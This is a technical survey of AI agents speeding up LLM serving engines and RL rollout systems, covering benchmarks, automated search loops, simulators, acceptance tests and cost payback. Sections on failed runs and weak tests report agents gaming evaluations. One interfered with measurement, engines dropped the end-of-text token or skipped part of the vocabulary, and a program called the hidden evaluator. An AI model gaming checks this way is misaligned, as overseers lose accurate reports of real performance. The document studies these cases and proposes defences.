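A test on larger hardware also showed a wide gap between the best agents and the rest. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents 12 hours and four GB300 GPUs to build an engine for a 320-billion-parameter model. At fixed token prices, Claude Opus 5.5's engine earned $11.52 per GPU-hour, 41% more than the $8.18 earned by SGLang with its published settings for the 320-billion-parameter model. GPT-6.1 Sol's engine earned $9.70. The other nine earned at most $1.47, and six of them scored zero.

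In the same 15-minute test, Opus 5.5's engine completed 983 requests and SGLang completed 705. Both generated text at almost exactly the same median speed, and the advantage of Opus 5.5's engine came largely from scheduling. It started with the requests that had the least new text to process, so short follow-up messages did not wait behind long prompts.

### Gains that build up over many sessions

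More time does not help every agent. Yeon and colleagues varied the time limit for three older models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2.42× after one hour, 3.37× after two and 3.24× after eight. More runs ended with an invalid server when the time limit was longer.

*SEIS* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let agents build on earlier work for much longer. The agents improved mini-sglang, a small serving engine, for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model handling one request at a time on an H100. They worked in chains of 20 sessions of up to two hours each. Each session inherited the code and notes of the one before, and an automatic check decided which versions could be inherited. Claude Opus 5 worked on 12 chains and GPT-5.6 Sol another 12.

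The best engine generated 1,942 tokens a second, 3.27 times the original's 594. It was 2.81 to 3.10 times as fast as vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA's serving engine) after Xu and colleagues had tuned those three engines' settings. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics and on finding information in long texts stayed within about one percentage point of the original's.

Most of the gain came from 8-bit kernels and from merging many small operations, which reduced kernel launches per token from 403 to 134. With speculative decoding turned off, the engine was still 3.08 times as fast as the original.

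Building on earlier sessions worked much better than starting again. The best of nine Opus sessions that started from the original engine reached a speedup of 1.99×. Each of these sessions began a chain in which later sessions built on earlier ones, and after 20 sessions the slowest chain had reached 2.88×.

Speculative decoding shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of this process. The instructions never mentioned it, but agents first considered it in session 5 and had a first working version in session 14. In session 10, an agent in one chain measured 1.9 tokens per checking pass, but each checking pass took as long as 2.2 ordinary passes, so the agent rightly decided against it. Better kernels later made checking faster, and speculation became worthwhile.

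Other chains rejected the method by mistake. Two had an off-by-one error in their simulations, which made each check appear to yield about 1.0 tokens instead of 2.30. Several also wrote in their notes that the engine's interface ruled the method out, and later sessions repeated the claim. Sharing work between chains helped. Once one chain had a working design, two others that could read its code adopted it within a single session, and one of those two produced the best engine of any chain.

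### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between these tests comes from their different baselines, so the table compares the best agent in each test with standard engines rather than with a plain or minimal server.

| Test | Time | Best agent's result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InferenceBench* | 2 hours | 2.0× | vLLM with default settings |
| *InferenceBench* | 2 hours | 0.70× | vLLM after parameter search |
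| *ServerBench* | 8 hours | 1.80–4.87× | better of vLLM and SGLang |
| *Singularity-Bench* | 12 hours | 1.41× | SGLang with published settings |
| *SEIS* | 20 sessions of up to 2 hours | 2.81–3.10× | three tuned engines |

The 8.08× gain in *InferenceBench* is only about twofold when measured against vLLM's default settings, and a tuned vLLM outperformed the agents. Only *InferenceBench* and *SEIS* compared agents with engines tuned specifically for the test.

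Results also depend heavily on the model generation. With the same time, hardware and agent software in *Singularity-Bench*, Claude Opus 5's engine earned $1.47 per GPU-hour and Claude Opus 5.5's earned $11.52. In *ServerBench*, Opus 5.5 scored 2.1 to 4.3 times as high as Opus 5 on the same three tasks. *InferenceBench* tested only models older than these two, so its results are a poor guide to what agents could do by late 2026.

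However, single runs vary too much for finer comparisons. Zhou and colleagues repeated the serving task with Opus 5.5 at lower reasoning-effort settings. The engine earned $11.07 at medium effort but only $7.31 at high effort, less than SGLang did. The high-effort run stopped after 7.2 of its 12 hours, although it was instructed to use them all. Across the four lower settings, the runs that worked longer earned more.

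Metrics account for another part of the difference. *ServerBench* gives no credit for a request that narrowly misses a latency target, so its 4.87× doesn't mean 4.87 times as many tokens. On Qwen3.5 9B, Sonnet 5.5's server produced tokens worth 6.42 times the GPU cost, compared with 5.56 times for Opus 5.5's. Opus 5.5 still scored higher because 79% of its value met the targets, compared with 68% of Sonnet 5.5's. The order might well be reversed for rollouts, because nobody is waiting for the first token.

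The standard engines were also at a disadvantage. Zhong and colleagues set the engines' load to maximize the value of all tokens, including those that missed the targets, while the agents could choose the load that gave the highest score.

The original engine in *SEIS* had unusually large inefficiencies to remove because the model was small. The model's 16-bit weights take up about 1.2 GB, which an H100 can read in 0.36 milliseconds, but the engine took 1.68 milliseconds per token, most of it overhead. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 4.8 milliseconds just to read its weights, so removing the same overhead would give a much smaller speedup.

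The measured speedup also depends on the test text. The best *SEIS* engine reached a speedup of 6.28× on the workload used during development, nearly twice its 3.27× on ordinary requests. The development workload forced every output to a fixed length, even if the model would have stopped sooner. Some of the resulting text was highly repetitive, which speculative decoding can easily predict. On the two most repetitive of the nine development tasks, speculative decoding yielded an estimated 4.2 tokens per check, compared with 1.9 on the other seven.

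Scores can also look low because the test is strict. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Φ-Bench*, set 85 tasks from real training and serving software, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored only 36.5%. But on tasks that reward speed, matching the reference solution earns nothing. If s is the agent's speedup and s_ref is the reference solution's, a valid solution that beats the reference earns

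score = ln(s / s_ref) / ln(s_ref), up to a maximum of 1

When the reference speedup is 1.5×, an agent that also reaches 1.5× scores 0, one that reaches 1.8× scores 0.45, and one that reaches 2.25× gets full marks. The score measures improvement over the reference, so 36.5% doesn't mean the model is about a third as good as an engineer.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.5% in the same test. This can be consistent with OpenAI's account of its work, because the benchmark score averages over every task, including the failures. A company can benefit from a model that often fails by running hundreds of experiments and deploying only the improvements that pass its checks, as long as those checks catch the failures.

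### How the failed runs went wrong

Agents that failed had often tested their server under easier conditions than it would later face, or had lost a version that worked. A lack of ideas was rarely the cause.

In *InferenceBench*, 117 of the 180 runs passed both the accuracy check and the check for cheating. Of the other 63, 34 failed or did not complete the accuracy check, 18 had no working server, and 11 broke the rules. Many agents had measured a better server during the run than the one they ended with. When Yeon and colleagues rescored each run by the best valid server measured at any point during the run, Claude Opus 4.6's speedup rose from 3.89× to 7.77×. With the best agent chosen for each of the four goals, the overall speedup rose from 8.62× to 12.34×, still below the 14.30× from the best search results.

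A stricter procedure recovered much of this loss for one model. Yeon and colleagues told the agent to measure a baseline, change one thing per experiment, log each result and keep the last 15 minutes for validation. They did not say which techniques to use. Claude Opus 4.7's valid runs rose from 5 to 11 out of 12, and its overall score rose from 2.25× to 8.61×, higher than any agent had reached with the ordinary instructions. GPT-5.4, which was already more reliable, improved only from 5.08× to 5.51×.

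In *ServerBench*, 8 of the 11 failed runs had shown a related symptom before submission. The Kimi K3 agent saw its cache of earlier text crash during a replay. A later test stored a piece of text once and passed, but storing the same text a second time crashed the server, and the crash recurred in the final evaluation. The Qwen3.8-Max agent changed the rule for admitting requests, then tested it with a short prompt and a small replay. The new rule left some long prompts waiting forever, and the final evaluation stalled on a 315,000-token prompt.

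Some engines in *Singularity-Bench* handled the main traffic but failed when the workload changed. One kept working on requests after the clients had disconnected. The accuracy questions queued behind this abandoned work, and all 560 timed out without any output.

An optimizing agent can also exploit gaps in its tests. In *SEIS*, an early engine removed the token that ends a text. It passed the speed test, where every output had a fixed length, but on ordinary questions it generated text up to the token limit every time. One of the final engines skipped about 39% of the vocabulary, yet its mathematics score fell by only 1.4 points. Xu and colleagues found the omission only by reading the code. If used to generate RL rollouts, such an engine could never produce the skipped tokens, however probable they were under the policy.

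Some of the cheating was easier to spot. In one *InferenceBench* run, the agent interfered with the measurement, which made the server appear to generate 118 million tokens a second. The server still passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers out of 500 against a threshold of 121.6.

Even the strongest agents can misjudge a noisy test. In one *ServerBench* run, Opus 5.5 submitted a version that it had measured at 2.99 in development but that scored 0.48 in the final evaluation. The development test happened to begin with unusually few parallel requests. The published score of 2.64 for the same setting comes from a different run. Scores from 5-minute tests were also too high in general, averaging 1.42 to 1.70 times those from 30-minute tests.

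The successful runs tested their changes more carefully. In runs that at least doubled the best standard engine's score, 49% of the design changes that agents kept had first improved performance on a relevant workload, compared with 25% in failed runs. In its successful Gemma run, Opus 5.5 shrank the cache to make the server run its rarely used recovery code. This exposed invalid outputs caused by uninitialized memory, and the agent fixed the fault before submitting.

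### Agents that work on RL rollouts

Little published work covers agents that speed up RL rollouts. In *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) survey the use of language models in areas from chip design to power management. They describe two uses, choosing quantization and handling stragglers (slow tasks, such as unusually long rollouts), as largely unexplored. The survey doesn't try to list every paper, so individual attempts may exist.

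*Singularity-Bench* includes one of the few direct tests. Agents started from a minimal framework and had 12 hours and four GB300s to write rollout and training systems for RL and use them to train GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter MoE model, as a coding agent. Zhou and colleagues compared the results with those from Miles, an open training framework, running synchronously on the same hardware for the same time.

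The three best agents collected between 4,259 and 8,193 training rollouts, 1.1 to 2.1 times the 3,840 that Miles collected. But they did not train on many more rollouts than Miles did, and their models were about as good. Each score in the table is the average share of tasks solved in two held-out sets.

| System | Weight updates | Rollouts used for training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0 | 0 | 38.4% |
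| Miles | 108 | 3,456 | 53.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 111 | 3,533 | 53.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81 | 2,788 | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68 | 4,352 | 51.7% |

The differences between Miles and the three agents are well within what chance could produce. The agents matched an expert-built system in half a day, which is a strong result for them. The result is weaker evidence about rollout speed, because the test scored the trained model and each system worked differently.

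Opus 5.5 built an asynchronous system with three GPUs for generation and one for training. For each task, it started with four rollouts and generated four more only if some succeeded and others failed, which reduced the compute wasted on groups whose rollouts all had the same outcome. It trained only 1.5 billion of the model's parameters, so sending new weights to the serving engines took about 0.8 seconds, compared with about 21 seconds in Opus 5's system, which trained all the parameters. Opus 5.5 also corrected for the train-inference mismatch with truncated importance weights.

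GPT-6.1 Sol chose a synchronous design that stopped collecting rollouts after 300 seconds and dropped every group that contained an unfinished rollout. This keeps steps short but risks biasing training towards tasks with quick rollouts.

The other eight agents all did significantly worse than Miles, and several of their systems failed silently, with faults that a count of completed rollouts would not have revealed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in Codex, wrote an export program that left out the trained expert weights. One of Kimi K3's systems restarted each round from 16-bit weights, and the rounding erased almost every update. In a system built by MiniMax M3, 369 of the 371 rollouts came from the untrained model.

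The test was also far smaller than production RL jobs. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes twelve such jobs that processed more than 80 million rollouts. At that scale, a system also has to recover from failures and adapt to changing workloads, which a 12-hour run on one server hardly tests. GPT-5.6 Sol handled hardware failures while training its draft model, but OpenAI does not report how often it succeeded.

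## Running an automated search for faster rollouts

In an automated search for faster rollouts, agents propose changes to the serving engine and the system keeps the ones that help. Agents can write changes quickly, but testing each one takes GPUs away from experiments. The GPU time needed for testing therefore largely determines how long the search takes and whether the faster rollouts save more GPU time than the search used.

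### The loop

Lee, Jeun and colleagues (2026), in *A2Optimizer*, describe such a loop for the customer-serving systems of a2sys, a company that sells access to open-weight models. Adapted to rollouts, it has seven steps:

1. Profile a few generation stages to find the bottleneck, such as a slow kernel or a KV cache so full that rollouts are preempted.
2. Propose one change that would relieve it.
3. Implement the change. A new setting only needs a restart, while a new kernel or scheduling rule needs code.
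4. Test correctness, and return a failed change to the agent with the error message.
5. Benchmark the whole engine at several batch sizes.
6. Accept the change if the gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise discard it.
7. Profile again after an accepted change, because the bottleneck may have moved.

To decide which kernel to work on, Lee and colleagues estimate the most that a better one could save:

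largest saving = kernel's share of the pass × (1 − fastest possible time / current time)

If a kernel takes 20% of a decoding pass and could at best run in half the time, improving it can save at most 10% of the pass's time. Lee and colleagues cite kernels that ran 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast in isolation but made the whole system at most 1.25 times as fast, so step 5 has to benchmark the whole engine.

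### What to decide before starting

The person running the search has to choose the workload, the metric, the GPU budget and the permitted changes.

The workload should use prompts from the real RL tasks, with weights from early, middle and late in a run. Rollouts should stop naturally, and the benchmark should include the long tail and any tool delays. Some of the workload should stay hidden from the agents. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) held back part of their data when they used language models to evolve a policy for renting cheap cloud machines. They used 30% of the recorded traces for the search and the full set for the final score. Scoring only on the unseen traces would be stricter.

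The best metric is the time to complete all the rollouts in a step, because one part of the system can get much faster without noticeably speeding up the whole. In another of their case studies, Cheng and colleagues evolved an algorithm that distributes a mixture-of-experts model's experts evenly across GPUs. It ran in 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 for a company's private version, but balanced the load no better. If a system rebalanced once per 100-second generation stage, this 13-fold speedup would shorten the stage by 0.02%.

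The acceptance threshold has to be larger than the measurement noise. Lee and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5%. If repeated benchmarks of the same engine have a standard deviation of 1%, the difference between two benchmarks has a standard deviation of 1.4%, and a change that has no effect will appear to gain more than 0.5% about 36% of the time. In the MXFP8 tests described earlier, two identically configured samplers differed by more than 2%. A team should therefore benchmark the unchanged engine several times to measure the noise before it sets the threshold.

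The budget should cover the final tests as well as the search. *Efficient GPU Agents* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), a talk from the inference provider Parasail, describes assigning GPUs to agents through a queue for a fixed time, so that experiments don't leave hardware idle or take capacity from customers. A research cluster could protect its training jobs the same way.

Permitted changes depend on how the new results will be used:

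| Effect of the change | Examples | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the policy's output distribution | Batch limits, rollout order, exact speculative decoding | Agents may try it freely |
| Changes token probabilities | 8-bit weights, deleting part of the KV cache | Only if the team will rerun its baseline |
| Changes which rollouts reach training | Dropping slow rollouts, a lower length limit | Only as a separate research decision |

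Agents should never be able to edit the benchmark, the reward code or the sampling settings.

### Where the search spends its time

Lee and colleagues ran the loop for 24 hours on eight H100s, with up to eight coding agents working in parallel on GLM-5.3-Flash, a 321-billion-parameter model. Benchmarking occupied the server for 18.8 of those hours. Seventeen changes reached the benchmark, and 11 were discarded, eight because they improved performance too little and three because they failed to start or to complete the measurement. The 11 discarded changes took 11.3 hours in total.

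One benchmark at five load levels took about 75 minutes. Starting the engine, warming it up and starting the test clients took 44.5 minutes of this, and the measurements took 25.6. Halving the measurement time would therefore shorten the benchmark by only about 17%.

Meanwhile, each of the eight coding-agent slots was idle 89% of the time. On average, the agent in each slot spent 36 minutes writing code, 21 testing it and 449 waiting. More agents would only have lengthened the queue for the GPUs. Lee and colleagues also tried starting new work as soon as the result for any change came in, without waiting for the rest of the round. This required more profiling on the same server, and the search took 14.8 hours to reach a speed that the original loop reached in 12.8.

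### Replacing most benchmarks with a simulator

A2Optimizer avoids most of this waiting with a simulator that runs on ordinary CPUs. The simulator has a table of measured times for every GPU kernel at many batch sizes and text lengths. It also has a model of the serving engine's scheduler, which replays recorded requests and groups them into passes. The simulator predicts speed by adding up the kernel times for every pass. A simulated benchmark takes about 4 minutes.

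The simulator has to change along with the engine. An agent that writes a faster kernel adds the kernel's measured times to the table. If an agent changes the scheduler, another agent makes the same change in the simulator. A test then runs the same workload through the engine and the simulator and compares every scheduling decision. Once eight changes have either passed in simulation or turned out to be ones the simulator can't model, A2Optimizer benchmarks the accepted changes together on GPUs and corrects the simulator's predictions.

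The table shows how long each method took to reach the best throughput that the ordinary loop achieved in 24 hours.

| Model | GPU benchmarks only | With the simulator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 12.8 h | 4.3 h | 3.0× |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.3 h | 5.2 h | 4.5× |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | about 23 h | 1.5 h | 15.1× |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23.8 h | 21.2 h | 1.1× |

The geometric mean is 3.9×, but one model contributes much of it. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the ordinary loop gained only 5% in 24 hours, and A2Optimizer passed that with its first choice of settings. The geometric mean for the other three models is about 2.5×. At the end of the 24 hours, A2Optimizer's throughput was 1.06 to 1.11 times that of the ordinary loop, so the simulator mainly helps by producing the gains sooner.

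### Where simulation misleads

The simulator leaves out CPU work, such as scheduling requests and launching kernels, so A2Optimizer benchmarks each change that reduces this work individually on the GPUs. In one run, it accepted four of six such changes, and they produced 42% of the total throughput gain. When Lee and colleagues doubled the number of changes per GPU benchmark to 16, the system profiled the real engine less often, found only three such changes, and accepted none. Leaving out CPU work could matter even more for rollouts, because it takes up a larger share of each pass when only a few rollouts are left.

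The predicted throughput was also off by 6.0% to 7.3% on average before each correction, more than ten times the 0.5% acceptance threshold. The method can still work because it compares two simulations, so any error they share cancels out, but an error specific to the new change remains. The later GPU benchmark tests the accepted changes only as a group, so a harmful one could go unnoticed among several good ones. Before adopting the final engine, a team could remove the largest changes one at a time and measure again.

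An inaccurate simulator can also cancel out the advantage of agents. Shen and colleagues describe tests of the Primus Tuning Agent, which chooses settings for distributed training. With a simple analytic simulator, an exhaustive search of 530 configurations found a projected gain of 8.6%, compared with 2.3% for the agent. Giving the agent a simulator calibrated with real benchmarks raised projected throughput by 36%, while replacing a general coding agent with the Primus agent added only 10%. It makes sense to improve the evaluator first and to run a plain parameter search for comparison.

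### Simulating tool use and changing workloads

Rollouts with tool calls need a different kind of simulator, because when each request arrives depends on when the previous one finished. Suppose a recorded turn ended after 10 seconds, its tool took 5 seconds, and the next request arrived at 15 seconds. An engine that finishes the turn in 6 seconds should receive the next request at 11 seconds. Replaying the recorded arrival times would still send it at 15 seconds, which hides the 4 seconds saved.

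*AgentServeSim* (Rajib, Zheng and Lou, 2026) describes a simulator that releases each turn only after the simulated previous turn and its tool call have finished. In 20 comparisons with real vLLM servers, the simulated mean time to complete an agent's task was within 5.5% of the measured value. A simulated test takes about one CPU-core-hour, while a real test uses two GPUs for three to six hours.

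Rajib and colleagues then had language models evolve two policies for 50 rounds each. The best rule for keeping caches during tool calls reduced mean completion time by 0.5%, and the best scheduling rule reduced it by 2.8%. Both gains were measured in the simulator and are smaller than its largest error, so they need confirmation on GPUs. For cache retention, 40 of the 48 candidates scored within 0.5% of one another, which suggests that the choice of rule hardly mattered for that workload. A team that sees scores this close together should look for improvements elsewhere.

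*AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan et al., 2026) repeats the search while the system is running. The system records recent traffic and replays it in a simulator that calculates speeds from the hardware's specifications. A language model then rewrites the code that decides when and how to redistribute work over the GPUs. In convergence tests, the search settled in less than 10 minutes. Workloads took 34% less time on average than with three existing serving systems, a 1.5× speedup.

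Much of this gain came from faster planning and less frequent or smaller reconfigurations. One of the existing systems usually needed more than 300 seconds to plan. An RL job on a fixed set of GPUs seldom replans, so it would probably gain less. Starting each search from the previous best policies could still help RL. When this helped, it cut search time by an average of 79%, but it made no difference when conditions changed sharply. It suits rollouts that lengthen gradually, while a move from mathematics to coding agents may need a search from scratch.

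### Acceptance tests for a rollout engine

Lee and colleagues checked that their final engines scored within 0.23 percentage points of the originals on mathematics and general knowledge. RL also uses the token probabilities, so a rollout engine needs further tests.

The first test compares the new engine's token probabilities with those of a trusted reference engine running the same weights. It should use text from both engines. Suppose the new engine can't produce certain rare tokens that together have a probability of 0.1% under the policy. On the new engine's own text, the KL divergence would rise by only about 0.001, which is easy to miss. But in text from the reference engine, about one token in a thousand would have zero probability under the new engine, or about 14 in a 14,000-token rollout. Those tokens would expose an engine that skips part of the vocabulary, as one did in the *SEIS*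 experiments.

An engine can also report the right probabilities but sample from them incorrectly. In the earlier two-token example, a faulty replacement rule in speculative decoding produced token A 61% of the time instead of 70%. To find such a fault, the team can generate the next token for one prompt 1,000 times and count how often each token appears. The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a nine-point difference is obvious.

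The team should compare output lengths separately by running the same prompts through both engines several times and measuring the mean length, a high percentile and the fraction of outputs that reach the length limit. A lost end-of-text token makes rollouts too long and a faulty stopping rule makes them too short, and either error can improve some measures of speed.

The engine also has to work at every batch size that occurs during a step. In Lee and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of simultaneous requests from 32 to 64 cut the original GLM engine's throughput from 81.9 to 28.8 tokens per second per GPU, while the optimized engine's rose from 124.8 to 144.1. Testing only at 32 requests would have missed most of that difference. One test should fill the KV cache until the engine preempts rollouts, then check that they resume correctly. Another should run a few rollouts to the full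 length limit and include questions about information near the beginning. The load test should include several weight updates, with the transfer checks described for low precision, and some canceled rollouts.

The last test is a short paired training run, for example 100 steps with three seeds on each engine. Each pair should use the same starting weights, prompt order and settings. The team can compare reward, response length, entropy and held-out accuracy. If final accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, three runs per engine can reliably detect only a loss of about five points or more. The team has to rely on the probability tests to find smaller faults, since those tests use far more data. A 100-step run would also miss most of the late collapses described earlier, so the first full experiment on the new engine should have a matching run on the old one.

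Before the switch, both engines can also generate rollouts from the same live prompts and weights while training uses only the old engine's output. Parasail tests changes to its serving systems similarly, sending the same customer traffic to the old and new versions. It then releases the new version gradually, with automatic rollback and a person involved.

### How a search exploits a weak test

A search keeps whatever scores well, even if the score comes from a fault in the test. Shen and colleagues found that several studies of evolved policies for AI clusters report such cases.

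In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the code that selects which tokens to keep when shrinking the KV cache. One rewrite dropped the instruction that limited the selection to the k best tokens. The policy then kept the entire cache and received an artificially high score because it lost no information. Poudel and colleagues fixed this by checking the number and validity of the selected tokens before scoring and treating any policy that fails the check as invalid, however accurate its answers are.

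Their search also produced a policy that worked only under the test conditions they evolved it in, with 12% of the cache discarded. It fell about 20 points behind existing methods when they discarded 25%, and about 40 points behind at 83%. A rollout engine tuned at one response length or batch size could also do poorly at others.

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a more direct exploit in a cloud-scheduling task. A program written by Gemini 3.5 Flash searched the list of running functions for the evaluator, used it to score several solutions and returned the best. This would fail in real use because there is no evaluator to call. The researchers found the exploit by reading the code. Because genuine solutions scored about 0.01, the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. Such a limit misses cheating that produces ordinary scores and would also reject a genuine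 solution that scored above it. It is safer to run the evaluator in a separate process that the program cannot access.

Rollout benchmarks have similar weaknesses:

| Score | How an engine could raise it without real progress | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | Continue past the natural end of the text | Output-length test |
| Rollouts per hour | End long rollouts early | Output-length test |
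| Speed on fixed prompts | Store answers from earlier runs | New prompts for every benchmark |
| Accuracy on short problems | Delete cache entries that only long texts need | Long-context test |

Hardware limits can also reveal benchmark errors. Without speculative decoding or smaller weights, the limit given earlier for one rollout from an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100 is about 210 tokens a second. If an engine's measured speed is higher than that, the benchmark is probably wrong.

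### When the search pays for itself

The time needed to recover the cost of a search is

payback time = GPU-hours spent / (capacity gain × number of GPUs that benefit)

A 24-hour search on eight GPUs uses 192 GPU-hours. If it increases experiment capacity by 10%, a cluster of 256 GPUs recovers those GPU-hours in 192 / (0.10 × 256) = 7.5 hours, while a cluster of eight GPUs takes 240 hours, or 10 days. In the 151.2-second RL step described earlier, generation must become about 1.16 times as fast to increase capacity by 10%.

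Lee and colleagues' coding agents also shared up to eight more GPUs for their own tests, which could double the total to 384 GPU-hours. The paired training test adds 600 steps, which take another 806 GPU-hours at 151.2 seconds per step on 32 GPUs. Half of those 806 GPU-hours are not extra if the runs on the old engine are part of a planned experiment.

| Costs included | GPU-hours | Payback on 256 GPUs | Payback on 8 GPUs |
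|---|---|---|---|
| Search server | 192 | 7.5 hours | 10 days |
| Also the agents' test GPUs | 384 | 15 hours | 20 days |
| Also the paired training runs | 1,190 | 47 hours | 62 days |

A team with eight GPUs would normally train a smaller model, so its paired runs would use less compute than this. It should still start with a search that uses less compute than a day-long agent search. The parameter searches in *InferenceBench* used one H100 for two hours. A 10% gain on eight GPUs would recover those 2 GPU-hours in 2.5 hours, not counting the compute for acceptance tests.

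Even a small gain can be worthwhile on a long run. Shen and colleagues cite OptiCo, a group of agents that raised the throughput of a training job by 2.0%, which would save about 1,280 GPU-hours over a trillion tokens. The language-model calls for one configuration cost $0.26, excluding the cost of building the evaluator, which a team can reuse in later searches.

When a team changes its model or hardware, it has to recalculate how long a search will take to save as much GPU time as it used, because the best kernels and settings may change too. Longer rollouts can have the same effect, because fewer fit in memory at once. If a team with eight GPUs changes its base model every two weeks, a search that needs 20 days to recover its GPU time will use more than it saves unless much of the work carries over to the next model. On 256 GPUs, the same search recovers its GPU time within the first day.

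## How many more experiments the cluster runs

OpenAI has reported two gains from GPT-5.6 Sol's work on the company's serving system. If both applied fully to RL rollouts, a fixed cluster could run about 1.24 to 1.36 times as many experiments. This range is illustrative, because OpenAI measured the gains on customer traffic and gives no figure for RL. A well-tuned cluster would probably gain less, while a badly tuned one could gain far more from techniques that are already public.

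### The estimate

OpenAI's 20% cut in serving costs means 1.25 times the output at the same cost, and its better draft model added more than 15%. If the two gains are independent, generation becomes 1.25 × 1.15 ≈ 1.44 times as fast. The table applies the step-speedup formula to three generation shares given earlier: 63% for Qwen2-VL-72B, 72% for NVIDIA's reasoning model and 87% for Kimi K2.

| Assumption | Generation speed | 63% share | 72% share | 87% share |
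|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gains apply fully and multiply | 1.44× | 1.24× | 1.28× | 1.36× |
| The 15% is already part of the 20% saving | 1.25× | 1.14× | 1.17× | 1.21× |
| Half of each gain carries over | 1.21× | 1.12× | 1.14× | 1.18× |
| Only the draft-model gain carries over | 1.15× | 1.09× | 1.10× | 1.13× |

At the 72% generation share, the cluster of 256 GB200s would finish 143 experiments of 1,000 steps in 30 days instead of 112. This ratio depends more on how much of the gain carries over than on the generation share. At 72%, it ranges from 1.10× to 1.28× depending on how much carries over, whereas moving from the lowest share to the highest changes the first row only from 1.24× to 1.36×.

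The estimate could also be too low. It leaves out better load balancing, which OpenAI says brought a dramatic saving, without giving a figure. The new kernels might also speed up the training engine's recomputation of log-probabilities, which uses the same kind of forward pass. If that stage of the NVIDIA step also ran 1.25× as fast, the total gain would be 1.31× instead of 1.28×.

### Customer traffic and rollouts

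A company that serves customers has to send each user text at some minimum speed, which limits how many requests it can batch together. Lee and colleagues explain that such a company wants the highest throughput that still meets this minimum. A faster kernel shortens each pass, which also lets the company enlarge the batch without falling below the minimum speed. An RL system can already run the largest batch that fits in memory, so it benefits only from the shorter passes.

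The gain also depends on the speed chosen for each user. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* tests, a 4-bit version of the model on four GPUs had 6.0 times the throughput per GPU of the 16-bit version on eight GPUs when each user received 50 tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second, the ratio was 4.2. Rollouts have no target speed, so neither figure predicts their gain.

The changing weights are a bigger problem for the gain from the draft model, because OpenAI tuned its draft model for a finished model. The improved size and structure might carry over to RL, but a team would have to train the draft model on its own policy's responses.

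New weights also create extra prefill. In Reflection's system, when the weights change during a multi-turn rollout, the engine recomputes all the earlier text at the next turn. For much of the run, it processed more new input tokens than it generated, even though over 94% of its input was already in the cache. If prefill and tool calls took 30% of generation time, a 1.15× speedup in decoding would speed up generation by only 1.10×.

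Batches are small in the long tail at the end of a step, so a better draft could help rollouts more than it helps customers. Kernels that are fast only with large batches would do little in that part of the step. If they made only the first 30 seconds of the 123-second Llama step described earlier 1.25 times as fast, the whole step would be 1.05 times as fast.

For a cluster that already runs a well-tuned engine, the lower rows of the table are therefore better planning figures than the first.

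### Where the cluster starts

The Allen Institute for AI achieved a speedup of much more than 1.44× when it rebuilt the RL system it had used for its previous models. *Olmo 3* reports the speed after each change, measured on one server for generation and one for training, each with eight A100s.

| System | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Original | 881 |
| With continuous batching | 975 |
| With better threading as well | 1,358 |
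| With in-flight weight updates as well | 2,949 |

With *in-flight weight updates*, the engine installs new weights without waiting for running rollouts to finish. The three changes together made the system 3.3 times as fast. In a longer run, one pass through the data took the new system 7 days on five servers, down from 14 days on nine. That reduced each pass from 126 server-days to 35, so the same servers could do 3.6 times as many such runs.

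The largest of these gains came from PipelineRL, a published method. *INTELLECT-3* also adopts continuous batching and in-flight updates from earlier systems, and describes them as critical for long rollouts. A team that lacks these techniques should adopt them before it runs an automated search.

The gain is smaller when the starting system is already more efficient. *CaPtain* (2026), a study of training models to control robots, describes optimizations that shortened a training round from 1,812 to 1,246 seconds, a 1.45× speedup. One of them, a faster attention kernel combined with a new prefill setting, raised the policy's throughput by 17.6%. After these changes, training was the bottleneck, so even faster rollouts would have let the cluster run more experiments only if the team had moved some of the generating GPUs to other work.

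### Gains that overlap

A team that uses several techniques can't multiply their separate speedups, because some of them save the same time. Asynchronous training already hides much of the generation time that speculative decoding would save, so speculation sped up NVIDIA's asynchronous steps less than its synchronous ones. Iso and colleagues also simulated a 235-billion-parameter model. On 32 or 128 GPUs, the rollout speedup from speculation fell markedly as they allowed more staleness, while on 512 or more it stayed fairly stable. Spreading the same rollouts over more GPUs gives each copy of the model a smaller batch, and speculation works better with smaller batches.

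Large batches weaken speculation for the same reason. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports that a trained draft head made Qwen3-8B over 2.5 times as fast at writing programs for competition problems with one request at a time, but slower than ordinary decoding when the maximum batch size was above 32. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes the same decline and finds it steeper for larger models. Mixture-of-experts models may be an exception. According to *SPEED-Bench* (2026), they rarely use up the GPU's arithmetic capacity because each token passes through only a few experts, although checking more tokens means loading more experts.

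Speculative decoding can speed up generation less when a team also shrinks the KV cache to fit more rollouts in each batch. Suppose an 8-bit cache makes generation 1.4 times as fast, and speculative decoding adds a further 1.5× with the old batches but only 1.2× with the new, larger ones. The combined speedup is then 1.68× instead of 2.1×. If generation originally took 72% of the run time, the cluster can run 1.41 times as many experiments instead of 1.61 times as many.

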